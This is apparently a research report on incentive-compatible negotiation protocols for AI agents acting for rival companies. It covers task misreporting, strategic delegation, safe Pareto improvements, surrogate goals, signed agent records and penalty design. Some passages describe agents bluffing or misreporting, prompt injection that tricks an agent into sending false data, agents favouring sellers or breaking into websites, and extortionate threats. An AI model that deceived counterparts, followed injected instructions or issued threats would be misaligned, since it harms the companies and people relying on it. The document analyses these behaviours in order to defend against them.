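- Costs are concave if new tasks Z never add more to a long list Y than to a shorter list X that it contains: c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). Courier routes have this property if the road network contains no loops. The short cut above breaks it, because the house adds nothing to agent 1's list and 2 units to the combined list.
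- Costs are modular if only duplicated tasks produce savings: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). This is true if every address has its own road from the depot, or if agents pay a fixed fee for each connection to an outside service.

The table gives Zlotkin and Rosenschein's results for two agents. In a fixed division, the agents split the tasks between them without a lottery, except to break a tie. In a general lottery, they split the tasks into any two lists and toss a weighted coin to decide who gets which list. "Can pay" means the lie helps in at least one encounter in at least one such domain.

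| Costs | Deals allowed | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Fixed division | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never pays* | A penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Subadditive | General lottery | Can pay | A penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Concave | Fixed division | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never pays* | Never pays | Never pays |
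| Concave | General lottery | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Fixed division | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never pays* | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | General lottery | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

The asterisks mark results that need a correction, which comes after the proof below.

Hiding a task can benefit an agent even when costs are modular. Suppose both agents have parcels for an address 1 unit away and for another 2 units away, each on its own road. Under a fixed division, honest agents toss a coin for the nearer address, and each expects to drive 3 units, including the return trip. If agent 1 hides its parcel for the near address, the division with the largest product of gains sends agent 1 there, so it delivers the hidden parcel and drives only 2 units.

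General lotteries can still reward an agent for hiding a parcel. Suppose there are six addresses, each a separate round trip of 2 units, and two agents each have parcels for five of them, with four addresses in common. If both are honest, each gains 4. If agent 1 hides its parcel for one of the shared addresses, the agents might agree on a lottery that sends agent 1 to two addresses, including the hidden parcel's, with probability 3/4, and to the other four with probability 1/4. Agent 1 then needs a separate trip for the hidden parcel only in the second case, so its expected gain is 4.5. Under an all-or-nothing deal, it would need that trip with probability 7/12, and its expected gain would be about 3.83, less than it gets by being honest.

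### The theorem and a gap in it

The middle row of the concave block shows Zlotkin and Rosenschein's strongest claim, which they first made in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* (1993). When two agents with concave costs negotiate over all-or-nothing deals, neither benefits from any lie, including any mixture of hidden, phantom and decoy tasks.

Suppose agent 1 adds decoys to its list. They raise the cost of the combined list by no more than they raise the cost of agent 1's own list, because costs are concave and the combined list contains agent 1's list. The apparent saving, c₁ + c₂ − C, therefore stays the same or grows, and agent 2 receives half of it. Agent 2 really gains this much, since the calculation already counts the cost of delivering the decoys. But the two agents together cannot gain more than they would have if agent 1 had been honest, because they still have to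 do all the genuine work. Since agent 2 gains at least as much as before and the total has not grown, agent 1 cannot gain more than it would have by being honest. The same reasoning covers phantoms, even before counting any penalty.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proof that an agent cannot gain by hiding tasks has a gap. One step holds only if the liar's true task list costs no more than its rival's. An agent with the more expensive list can sometimes gain by hiding a task, even when costs are modular.

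Suppose agent 1 hides a parcel for an address where agent 2 also has a parcel. The combined list stays the same. If hiding the parcel lowers agent 1's declared cost by h, its expected share of the combined work falls by h/2, because the agents split the saving equally. But agent 1 has to make a separate trip whenever agent 2 does the combined work. If that trip costs h, agent 1 gains from the lie when agent 2 does the work less than half the time. In the ring-road example, the lie saved agent 1 an expected 1 unit, but agent 2 had a 5/8 chance of doing the work, so the separate trip added an expected 5/8 × 2 = 1.25 units.

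Now suppose there are five addresses, each a separate round trip of 2 units. Agent 1 has parcels for all five, and agent 2 has parcels for two of them. Their declared lists require 10 and 4 units of driving, and the combined list requires 10. If both are honest, agent 1 does all the work with probability 0.8 and expects to drive 8 units. If agent 1 hides one of the two shared parcels, its declared list requires only 8 units and the probability falls to 0.7. It must still deliver the hidden parcel itself when agent 2 does the declared work, so it expects to drive 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 units. Agent 2's expected driving rises from 2 to 3 units.

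So the three entries with asterisks are safe only when the liar's list costs no more than its rival's. This matters in a market where a few large companies deal with many small ones, because the large company is the one that can profit from hiding work.

In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that agents could uncover a lie only during the negotiation, but better records can expose one afterwards. If the depot logs every parcel that a courier collects, the courier's rival can later compare the log with the declared list, and the protocol can penalise a hidden parcel as it would a phantom one. A log is less useful against decoys, because the empty box really is on the shelf, but decoys don't benefit the courier anyway where costs are concave.

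### When the assumptions fail

The theorem requires both agents to know how much work any list would take. This is reasonable with a road map, but two companies that share computing jobs may not know how efficiently the other runs them. An agent could then declare its true list but misstate how much work the list would take it. In the ring-road example, suppose agent 1 has no parcel to hide but claims that it could serve its list alone for 6 units instead of 8. The probability falls to 3/8 as before, but this time agent 1 has no separate trip to make, so it expects to drive 3 units instead of 4.

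The agents must also be equally good at the work. Suppose driving the ring costs 8 units for agent 1 and 12 for agent 2. Their total cost is lowest if agent 1 always drives it, but agent 1 gains nothing from that unless agent 2 pays for the service. If they bargain over the payment and their costs are private, they face the kind of conflict Myerson and Satterthwaite described.

The theorem also leaves out repeated meetings, which give both sides more information. A company that sees a competitor's van outside an address missing from its declared list will be suspicious the next morning. But after a month of declared lists, a large courier will also know that its own list nearly always costs more, which is the information it needs to choose a decoy or decide whether to hide a shared parcel.

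Once a third company joins, a concession can be defined in several ways, and Endriss lists seven. For example, a new proposal might have to be better for every other agent, for at least one of them, or for the worst-off. If it only has to be better for at least one, an agent can alternate between two proposals forever, with each switch counting as a concession. The other six definitions guarantee that the talks end.

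Allowing only two-party deals doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Endriss's examples, three agents sit in a circle, each holding its second choice of three items. Each agent likes its left-hand neighbour's item best and its right-hand neighbour's item least. Any swap between two agents would leave one of them with its least favourite item, so nobody trades, even though all three would get their favourites if each passed its item to the right.

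Other protocols do not define a concession. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) specifies two. In one, agents take turns to make an offer, accept the latest one or walk away. In the other, all the agents make offers and then vote on them, and none can walk away during the talks. Competing companies would probably insist on the first, since the right to leave protects their outside option.

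Alternating offers don't ensure honesty, so the parties need a separate step for it. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, describes how independent data servers can decide which of them will store new files. The servers first broadcast their private information, and the group punishes any server it catches lying. Each server then proposes an allocation. The proposal that scores highest on an agreed measure, such as the sum of the servers' gains, becomes the opening offer, which the other servers accept at once.

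The selection step is needed because almost any result could otherwise be stable. Kraus reports that, for every allocation that no server finds worse than leaving the negotiation, some set of strategies leads to that allocation and no server gains by changing its own strategy. Under the revelation rules, each server also had an interest in reporting honestly, and the servers did better than under the fixed policy that NASA's data centres used at the time, which assigned files by topic.

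A language model may misreport even when it loses by doing so, and none of these proofs cover that case. The bidders in Mammadli and colleagues' second-price auction only had to name a number, while an agent that negotiates in ordinary language has many more chances to bluff or to reveal its owner's list. A company can avoid some of this by having conventional software declare the list and calculate p, since an all-or-nothing deal leaves nothing to negotiate once both lists are submitted.

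## Removing the gain from building an aggressive agent

Once two couriers have declared honest lists, software can calculate who drives without any bargaining. Most deals between companies, though, leave something to bargain over, such as a price. A company can then gain at its rival's expense, without misreporting anything, by building an agent that is harsher than the company itself.

Suppose two companies can fill an order worth 10 only if they work together, and their agents have one afternoon to agree on a split. Company A would rather have 3 than nothing. But it instructs its agent to refuse anything below 7, makes sure nobody at A can overrule the agent during the talks, and shows the instruction to company B. B's agent can now take 3 or lose the order, so it takes 3.

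Economists call this strategic delegation. A's agent tells the truth when it announces that it will walk away from 6, so a truthful protocol doesn't help. Such a protocol gives an agent no reason to misreport its goals, but the company is still free to choose those goals. Unlike hiding a parcel, which helps a courier only while its rival doesn't know about it, building a hard agent helps a company only if the rival knows how hard the agent is.

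Thomas Schelling described the value of binding oneself in advance in 1960, and John Vickers applied the idea to firms and their managers in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) worked out what happens when every owner uses a manager's incentives this way. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards the manager for extra output by more than it adds to profit. If they compete on price with differentiated products, owners give their managers incentives to price less aggressively, because a rival that expects high prices will raise its own.

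For example, suppose two firms have no production costs, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each produces 4 and each firm earns 16. Now suppose one owner judges its manager on profit plus 3 for every unit sold, and the rival can see this. That manager produces 6 and the rival cuts back to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. But the rival's owner can offer a bonus too. If each owner picks the best bonus given the other's, both offer 2.4 a unit and each firm earns only 11.52. The price falls from 4 to 2.4, which benefits customers, so a protocol that removed this aggression would help the firms at the customers' expense. But when two agents that bargain hard fail to agree on a joint order, the customer loses along with the firms.

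### Dividing 10

Suppose each company can build either a moderate agent, which proposes an equal split but gives way to a hard agent, or a hard agent, which insists on 7.

| | B moderate | B hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A moderate** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A hard** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken. A company does best with a hard agent if the other company's agent is moderate, and with a moderate agent if the other's is hard. In two equilibria, one company builds a hard agent and the other a moderate one, and each company prefers the equilibrium in which it gets 7.

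In another equilibrium, both companies choose at random. If a company's rival builds a hard agent with probability h, a moderate agent earns 5(1 − h) + 3h = 5 − 2h on average and a hard agent earns 7(1 − h). These are equal when h is 0.4, and each company then expects 4.2. The talks fail 16% of the time because both agents are hard, and the companies lose an average of 1.6 out of 10 between them.

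The companies could try to agree on an equal split before building their agents. But a company that expects its rival to give way expects a payoff of 7, so it won't sign a contract that gives it 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a company has a reason to claim it expects its rival to give way even if it doesn't.

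### Why a softer failure can backfire

The companies could instead make failure less costly, but this can leave both worse off. Suppose a broker completes the order when talks fail, for a fee of 2 that leaves 4 for each company. A hard agent then gets more than a moderate one would, whether it faces a moderate agent (7 rather than 5) or a hard one (4 rather than 3), so both companies build hard agents. The broker handles every order and each company gets 4, less than the 4.2 it expected without the broker.

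A smaller improvement can do more damage. If each company gets f after a failure, and f is below 3, each uses a hard agent with probability 2/(5 − f) in the mixed equilibrium, which increases as f rises.

| Each company's payoff if talks fail | Chance of a hard agent | Chance that talks fail | What each company expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20% | 4% | 4.60 |
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 4.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 4.00 |
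| 2 | 67% | 44% | 3.67 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 4.00 |

The companies could instead make failure worse, for example by each lodging a deposit of 5 that they lose if the talks fail. This works well in equilibrium, but a company that misjudges its rival loses the deposit as well as the order.

### Same choices, better failures

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way to keep the deterrent while reducing the harm from conflict. In its example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert or yield it, and it can send soldiers or only the country's leader. By default both send soldiers, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both also demand the desert, they go to war and each receives a payoff of −3.

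The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send no soldiers and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as the war. The commissions then weigh the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, but if both demand the desert, the result is a harmless standoff worth 1 to each country instead of a war. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, and replacing the war with the standoff raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

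A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every party at least as well off, however the agents would have played the original. The parties don't have to predict an equilibrium or agree on what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents never choose a dominated action, and that removing one doesn't change what they do. They also assume that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in action names and payoff scale.

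The companies with the joint order can do the same. They hire the broker, but each instructs its agent to value failed talks at 0. Each must also let the agent, rather than its managers, choose between a hard and a moderate position, because the managers know that failure is really worth 4. The agents face the original table, so in the mixed equilibrium each is still hard 40% of the time. The talks still fail 16% of the time, but each company gets 4 when they do, which raises its expected payoff to 4.2 + 0.16 × 4 = 4.84. If the agents would have settled on 7 and 3, they still do, and nobody is worse off.

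*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to an outsider who decides which game other people will play. Protocol designers are in this position, and they can sometimes show that one protocol is better for everyone than another without knowing which equilibrium the agents would reach under either.

### Holding companies to their instructions

If company A secretly tells its agent that failure is worth 4, the agent will always take the hard position. If B's agent still takes the hard position 40% of the time, A expects 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8 instead of 4.84. If B does the same as A, both companies are back to 4. The arrangement therefore works only if each company can verify the other's instructions and neither can privately go back to its old ones.

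Oesterheld and Conitzer make each agent's instructions conditional on the other's. An agent values failure at 0 and accepts the broker if its rival has matching instructions. Otherwise, it takes the hard position and refuses the broker. A company that doesn't join can then get at most 3, so it does better by joining. If agents instead played the original game against outsiders, a company could stay out, commit its agent to the hard position and get 7.

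Verification may be difficult, especially if people rather than programs make the decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for promises that others can check afterwards by watching the parties' actions. In one scheme, the parties write down moves in a "token game", having promised in advance which real actions will follow from each combination of moves. Nobody has to treat an outcome as better or worse for them than it is, because the real payoffs follow the same pattern as the original ones.

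Token games can't help with the joint order. To keep the pattern, the companies could change each side's payoffs only by stretching or shifting them uniformly. The 5–5 and 7–3 splits already use the full 10, so one company can't get more from either split without the other getting less. If those payoffs stay the same, keeping the pattern means that the payoff for failure also stays at 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get around this problem by adding an outside investor. Before the talks, the companies could sell the investor the right to collect the 8 that the broker saves if the talks fail. With a 16% chance of failure, the right is worth 1.28 on average, so each company receives 0.64 in advance. Failure then leaves the companies with nothing more, so they can tell their agents the truth, and neither has a reason to change its instructions secretly. Each company expects 4.2 + 0.64 =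 4.84, the same as before.

The investor gains 8 from a failure, so it might cheat by paying one company to bargain hard. The companies might also sell the right and then quietly agree on an equal split, so a careful investor would probably pay less than 1.28.

### Companies that count on the fallback

The figure of 4.84 holds only if the agents are no harder than before. But a company might choose a harder agent months earlier because it knows a fallback will be available. If each agent is independently hard with probability h, each company expects 5 − h² with the broker, which is still better than the original 4.2 unless h rises above about 89%. If the fallback were worth only 1 to each company, the limit would be about 45%, which leaves little room above the original 40%.

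The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, argues that a party should join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead to higher demands against it. The group considers two tests in its research agenda. The weaker test requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins. The stronger one requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made had it known from the start that its counterpart would refuse. An agent that demands 60% from everyone passes the weaker test, but it fails the stronger one if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a fallback. The group has not settled which test is necessary.

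The companies may also disagree about the fallback. If the broker's 8 could be split 5–3 or 3–5, they have to bargain again over the split. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. Each program works out what the programs' original plans would lead to. If the result is wasteful, each program proposes an improvement, and they adopt it if the proposals match. For example, two scheduling assistants that would miss a meeting because each insists on a different time could agree to fall back to a third time that neither likes much.

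Under certain assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party will want to accept a fallback that gives each party the least it could get in any efficient outcome. For the joint order, this is 3 each. A rival gets no more from this fallback than it would by giving way, so offering it shouldn't weaken a company's bargaining position. But the guarantee is modest, because two companies that always built hard agents would also get 3 each. The proof also assumes that nobody treats a company worse for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this assumption might fail if agents set their demands by crude signals, such as whether a rival uses fallbacks at all.

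### Races to commit

If companies can commit at different times, the first to lock in a hard agent gets 7 and the second gets 3. That difference of 4 gives both a reason to spend money on speed and to commit before they understand the deal. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that judge actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives way to a rival that committed first, even if the rival created the situation maliciously, so the rival gains by committing first.

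A communication delay can make both sides lose. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. A promise to withdraw the demand if it conflicts with the rival's may not help, because a rival that knows about the promise can demand more and wait for the withdrawal.

More capable agents won't necessarily avoid this. The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the solution could stop slightly overlapping demands from escalating into disaster.

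### Threats made to extract concessions

An agent makes an extortionate threat when it says it will harm someone unless it gets a concession, and it would otherwise have no interest in doing the harm. A company that says it will buy from another supplier is not making such a threat, because it is only using its outside option. A penalty for breaking a rule is not extortionate either if the company accepted the rule beforehand.

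*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless its rival leaves a local market. Suppose leaving would cost the target $200 and earn the threatener $200, while the advertisements would cost the target $300. If the target's agent gives in half the time and the threatener always carries out the threat when the agent refuses, the threatener expects to gain $50 and the target expects to lose $250.

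Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an agent an extra goal that means nothing to its owner, so that threats might target it instead. For example, the target could make its agent dislike the threatener burning $100 as much as it dislikes the advertisements. If the threatener switches to this threat, it still expects to gain $50. The target now expects to lose only $100, because a refused threat does it no harm. The target can adopt a surrogate goal on its own, as long as the threatener believes the goal is real.

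The threatener also has to find the new threat at least as attractive as the old one. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) points out that the target may not know how much each threat would damage the threatener's reputation. If burning money would look worse to the threatener's customers than running the advertisements, the threatener will keep threatening to run the advertisements. To compensate for such risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent slightly more willing to give in to the surrogate threat.

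Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat, here a threat to burn money, like an ordinary one. They generated scenarios with GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each of the final 101 scenarios had an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat, and the researchers compared how often a model gave in to each. A prompt that explained surrogate goals worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked best, and a procedure with three separate requests to the model came close. The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Because the last request leaves out the original threat, the model can't refuse more often on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

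The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are well behind current models, and allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. The researchers had to adjust their prompts beforehand because some models never gave in and others gave in to pointless threats. No threatener took part, so the results don't show whether real opponents would switch to the surrogate threat.

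### Which rules to write into the protocol

A protocol can end the race by collecting sealed instructions until a deadline and opening them together. No company then gains by submitting early, but simultaneous choices can still clash, as they do in 16% of talks over the joint order. A company can also commit outside the protocol, for example by signing a contract under which it pays a fine if it accepts less than 7. The protocol can require companies to disclose such contracts, though hidden ones are hard to detect.

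Companies must disclose their agents' instructions only after the instructions are sealed. If B can see A's instructions while it can still change its own, A can profit from an aggressive agent, as strategic delegation describes. Companies will object that their instructions contain trade secrets, such as the lowest price they would accept. They may need to reveal only how their agents value failure and when the fallback applies, perhaps to an auditor rather than to each other. They should also disclose which model they use, since switching from one Granite model to another alone changed how an agent played Chicken.

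The protocol could also refuse to enforce any concession that an agent wins by a threat. If the company in the advertising example knows this, it has no reason to make the threat, since carrying it out would cost $100 and gain nothing. But if it doesn't believe the rule will be enforced, or has already bound its agent to act, the target loses $300. Companies might abuse the rule by calling every unwelcome demand a threat. An agent that rejects 6 out of 10 as extortion is simply a hard agent. To prevent this, the protocol should apply the rule only to harmful actions that the threatener would not take if the target were unable to respond.

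This rule is easiest to apply when the threat appears in the negotiation log. A company that expects threats outside the log can give its agent a surrogate goal, even if its rivals haven't signed the protocol.

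## Detecting violations and setting penalties

A rule against threats changes what a company earns only if someone can show that its agent made a threat. The charge of 1.5 made cooperation dominant in the data-sharing game on the assumption that every defection is detected. Real monitors miss some violations and sometimes accuse a company that complied, and both errors limit what a penalty can do.

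Protocol designers can take the work in this order:

1. Define a violation that someone other than the violator can observe.
2. Record the facts that would reveal it.
3. Tie each agent to a company that can pay.
4. Decide who settles disputes, and on what evidence.
5. Set the penalty.

The penalty comes last because the right size depends on how often the earlier steps go wrong.

### Violations that leave a trace

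"Send accurate data" is a poor rule for the data-sharing companies because the recipient often can't tell a false record from an unusual delivery. A better rule would require a record for every parcel that left the depot that day, with a delivery time within ten minutes of the time on the customer's receipt. Anyone with the depot's log and the receipts can check this with a short program. A company could still send data that is useless in ways the rule doesn't cover, so the protocol designers must decide which gaps justify a longer rule.

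Some misconduct looks the same to an observer as legitimate behaviour. An agent that refuses an offer of 6 out of 10 may be following an aggressive instruction, or its company may have a better offer elsewhere. A rule requiring good-faith bargaining would punish both, so it is better to remove the gain from aggression than to penalise it.

One party's own records are weak evidence. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents from different makers, the agent that does a task also keeps the task's history. Before version 1.0, a client that lost its task numbers also lost the work, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* guide. Version 1.0 lets the client list its past tasks, but the agent holding the history may still return fewer messages than the client requests.

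A company that expects disputes should therefore keep its own copies of the messages, and both sides should sign what they send so that neither can rewrite the exchange later. Both can keep the messages private until a dispute arises by sending only a hash of each one to a neutral log. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. In a dispute, the company produces the message and the judge checks it against the logged hash.

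### What signatures prove

An agent that offers its services through A2A publishes an Agent Card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The provider can sign the card, though A2A doesn't require it. To sign it, the provider puts the card into a standard form, so that identical contents always give identical text, and then computes a signature with a secret key. A client with the matching public key can confirm that the card comes from the claimed provider and that nobody has changed it since signing.

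An attacker might swap an agent's card before it reaches the machine that serves it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes this gap in the company's own system, which checked the identity of a running agent but not the origin of its card. Red Hat's engineers added a second signature, which the build system applies when it produces the card. The signature records the code repository and version the card came from, and a copy goes into a public log that nobody can edit. The identity check shows that the card belongs to the program serving it, and the build signature shows that a known pipeline produced it. Red Hat acknowledges that neither proves the agent has the skills it claims.

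Red Hat's system blocks cards with an invalid build signature but accepts cards with none, so that older agents keep working. An attacker could presumably get past this check by substituting an unsigned card. Companies that rely on signatures for penalties will need to set a date after which they reject unsigned cards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines signed records for purchases by a shopping agent, including those that no human approves individually. Suppose a company lets its agent buy up to 100 hours of computing time at no more than $2 an hour. An employee signs these limits on a screen that must run without a language model. When the agent has found a seller, the seller signs a description of the order. The agent then signs a Checkout Mandate, which shows the seller that the agent may buy this order, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent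 may pay for it. Both contain the order's hash, so the agent can't attach its approval to a different order. Conventional software checks the order against the employee's limits, and the seller and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The specification requires all this because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. It also forbids an agent from presenting the same limits for a second order unless the first was rejected. Otherwise, an agent with permission to buy 100 hours could buy 100 hours from each of several sellers.

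In a dispute, a judge recomputes the order's hash, checks that both mandates refer to that order, and matches each receipt to its mandate. If everything matches, the judge has good evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 does not specify how to resolve the dispute or how long companies must keep the records.

None of these documents shows that the agent acted honestly. If it bought at $1.95 an hour from a seller it had reason to favour, while another charged $1.20, every signature would still be valid. The receipts also don't show whether the seller delivered the 100 hours. To penalise both failures, the companies would have to log the offers the agent received and the hours the buyer used.

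### From agent to company

An agent has no money of its own to lose, so someone has to connect it to a company that does. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding. It involves authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate and a registry link a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary can withhold the name from the other side until someone has a claim, which should suit rivals that don't want each other to know what they are buying.

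Chan and colleagues also propose an identifier for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and histories. When an agent divides a job among sub-agents, each piece may look harmless, and only a shared identifier connects them. Existing identifiers don't do this well, because internet addresses change and several users can share one, while a login token for one service doesn't show what the agent did on another.

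Even the company running the agents may be slow to recognise them as its own. If it has thousands working at once and no common record of what each one did, it might take days to discover that some had broken into another firm's website.

The protocol should also specify which company is liable for an agent's violations. If a large firm can register each agent to a new subsidiary with no assets, the identifier will lead to a company that cannot pay the penalty. Binding agents to the parent company, or having the parent guarantee payment, avoids this.

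Some companies may offer an auditor's certificate of how their agent behaves instead of accepting liability. Chan and colleagues warn that auditors can be incompetent or captured. They give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. They cite Edelman's evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites probably had more to gain from being certified. A certificate can help a company decide whether to deal with an agent, but a judge shouldn't treat it as proof that the agent complied on a particular day.

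### When a new identity is free

A penalty has little effect if the company can return the next day under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the harm this does to everyone else. In its model, random pairs from a large population play a game in each round. The payoffs are those of the data-sharing game with 1 subtracted from each, so mutual cooperation gives 1, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its victim gets −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

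If names were permanent, players could defect against anyone who had just misbehaved, and this would be enough to sustain cooperation. When players can change names freely, one can defect, gain an extra payoff of 1 and return as a newcomer. The players could agree that everyone would stop cooperating for good after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole population.

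In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers always cooperate with veterans, but veterans sometimes defect against newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave each round, and ignoring mistakes, veterans defect against newcomers about 58% of the time under Friedman and Resnick's formula. A newcomer's expected payoff is then about −0.05 in its first round, while a veteran's is about 1.06. A veteran that defects and changes its name gains 1 now but loses 1.11 in the next round if it is still playing. Since it has a 90% chance of still playing, its expected loss is also 1, and changing names no longer gives it a net gain.

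This also penalizes genuine newcomers, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95 a round. The loss is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, so it would be about 14% if a quarter left. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Starting newcomers on small deals is less efficient than dues, because dues benefit the veterans who collect them. In business, dues could mean making a new company's agent pay before delivery or accept a lower price.

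An entry fee has the same effect as dues without any defection, but it can keep poorer players out when some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the players leave each round, and a wealthy player values each unit of money a hundredth as much as a poor one does. The fee would have to be at least 111 to deter the wealthy player. A poor player wouldn't join, because it expects to earn only 10 during its whole time in the game.

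Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a permanent identifier that doesn't reveal its owner. In their analogy, a player writes its new name on a letter, seals the letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and writes its real name on the outside. An intermediary checks that the player hasn't asked for a signature before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The player can then prove that its new name is the only one it will ever get, and the intermediary never sees that name. Encryption can do the same electronically.

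For companies, the intermediary would have to issue one identifier to each corporate group. Otherwise a company could get more identifiers through its subsidiaries, which would bring back the original problem. An intermediary that never learns which company has which name also conflicts with identity binding, because it can't reveal the company after a violation. The protocol can then collect penalties only from money the company has already deposited.

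### Settling disputes

The judge should be someone whom neither company can replace during a case, and the protocol should list in advance the records that count. It also has to penalize missing records, because violators will discard their logs if the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for the violation the logs would have revealed. The simplest remedy is to impose the full penalty when a company can't produce a record it had a duty to keep, with an exception for failures that the neutral log confirms.

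Blame is harder to assign when an agent has been hijacked. In prompt injection, a message contains hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for its owner's. Suppose B's message tricks A's agent into sending false data. The records correctly show that A's agent broke the rule, but B caused the violation and may collect compensation for it. Holding A fully liable would encourage A to build a more resistant agent, but would also encourage B to send such messages. A protocol can reduce this problem by treating a proven hijacking as a violation by the sender.

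Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could agree to reverse a transaction if an independent party finds that one agent hijacked the other. Reversal works for a payment but can't undo physical damage, and sellers may resist it because they can't plan around orders that might be canceled. Reversal also gives companies less reason to supervise their agents, since someone else will fix the agents' mistakes. To limit this, Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms, such as a premium or a deductible, so that the company still bears some of the cost.

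### How large the penalty can be

Whether a penalty can work depends on five numbers: the company's gain from a violation (g), the chance that it pays the penalty after a violation (p), the chance that it pays after complying (q), the value of taking part in one interaction compared with staying out (v), and the size of the penalty (F).

A company that complies expects v − qF, and a company that violates expects v + g − pF. Complying is better when

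v − qF > v + g − pF, which means F > g/(p − q).

A company that stays out gets 0, so a compliant company will take part only when

v − qF > 0, which means F < v/q.

For example, suppose a violation gains 10 and taking part is worth 2. If monitors catch 20% of violations and wrongly punish 1% of compliant acts, the penalty must be more than 10/0.19, or about 53, and less than 2/0.01 = 200. Any amount in between deters violations and keeps honest companies in. If the monitors wrongly punish 5%, the penalty must be more than about 67 and less than 40, which is impossible.

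| Violations caught | Compliant acts punished | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below | Does any penalty work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 53 | 200 | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | 67 | 40 | No |
| 40% | 5% | 29 | 40 | Yes |
| 40% | 10% | 33 | 20 | No |

A penalty can meet both conditions only if p/q > 1 + g/v. In this example, a violation must be more than six times as likely as a compliant act to bring a penalty. A more sensitive monitor doesn't help if its false alarms rise in proportion, as the second and fourth rows show.

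When a penalty deters violations, every penalty the protocol collects comes from a company that did nothing wrong. With a penalty F of 60 and a false positive rate q of 1%, compliant companies lose an average of 0.6 out of the 2 they gain from each interaction. With F at 150, they lose 1.5. This is a reason to set F near the bottom of the range. But protocol designers rarely know g, the gain from a violation, exactly, and if it might be 20 instead of 10, the minimum F rises from 53 to 105.

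A violation may occasionally be worth far more than usual. If one large order offers a gain of 1,000, the minimum penalty is over 5,000, well above the limit of 200. The companies could instead split the order into smaller ones, so that no single violation is worth as much, or pay for a thorough audit of the large order.

### Appeals and repeated findings

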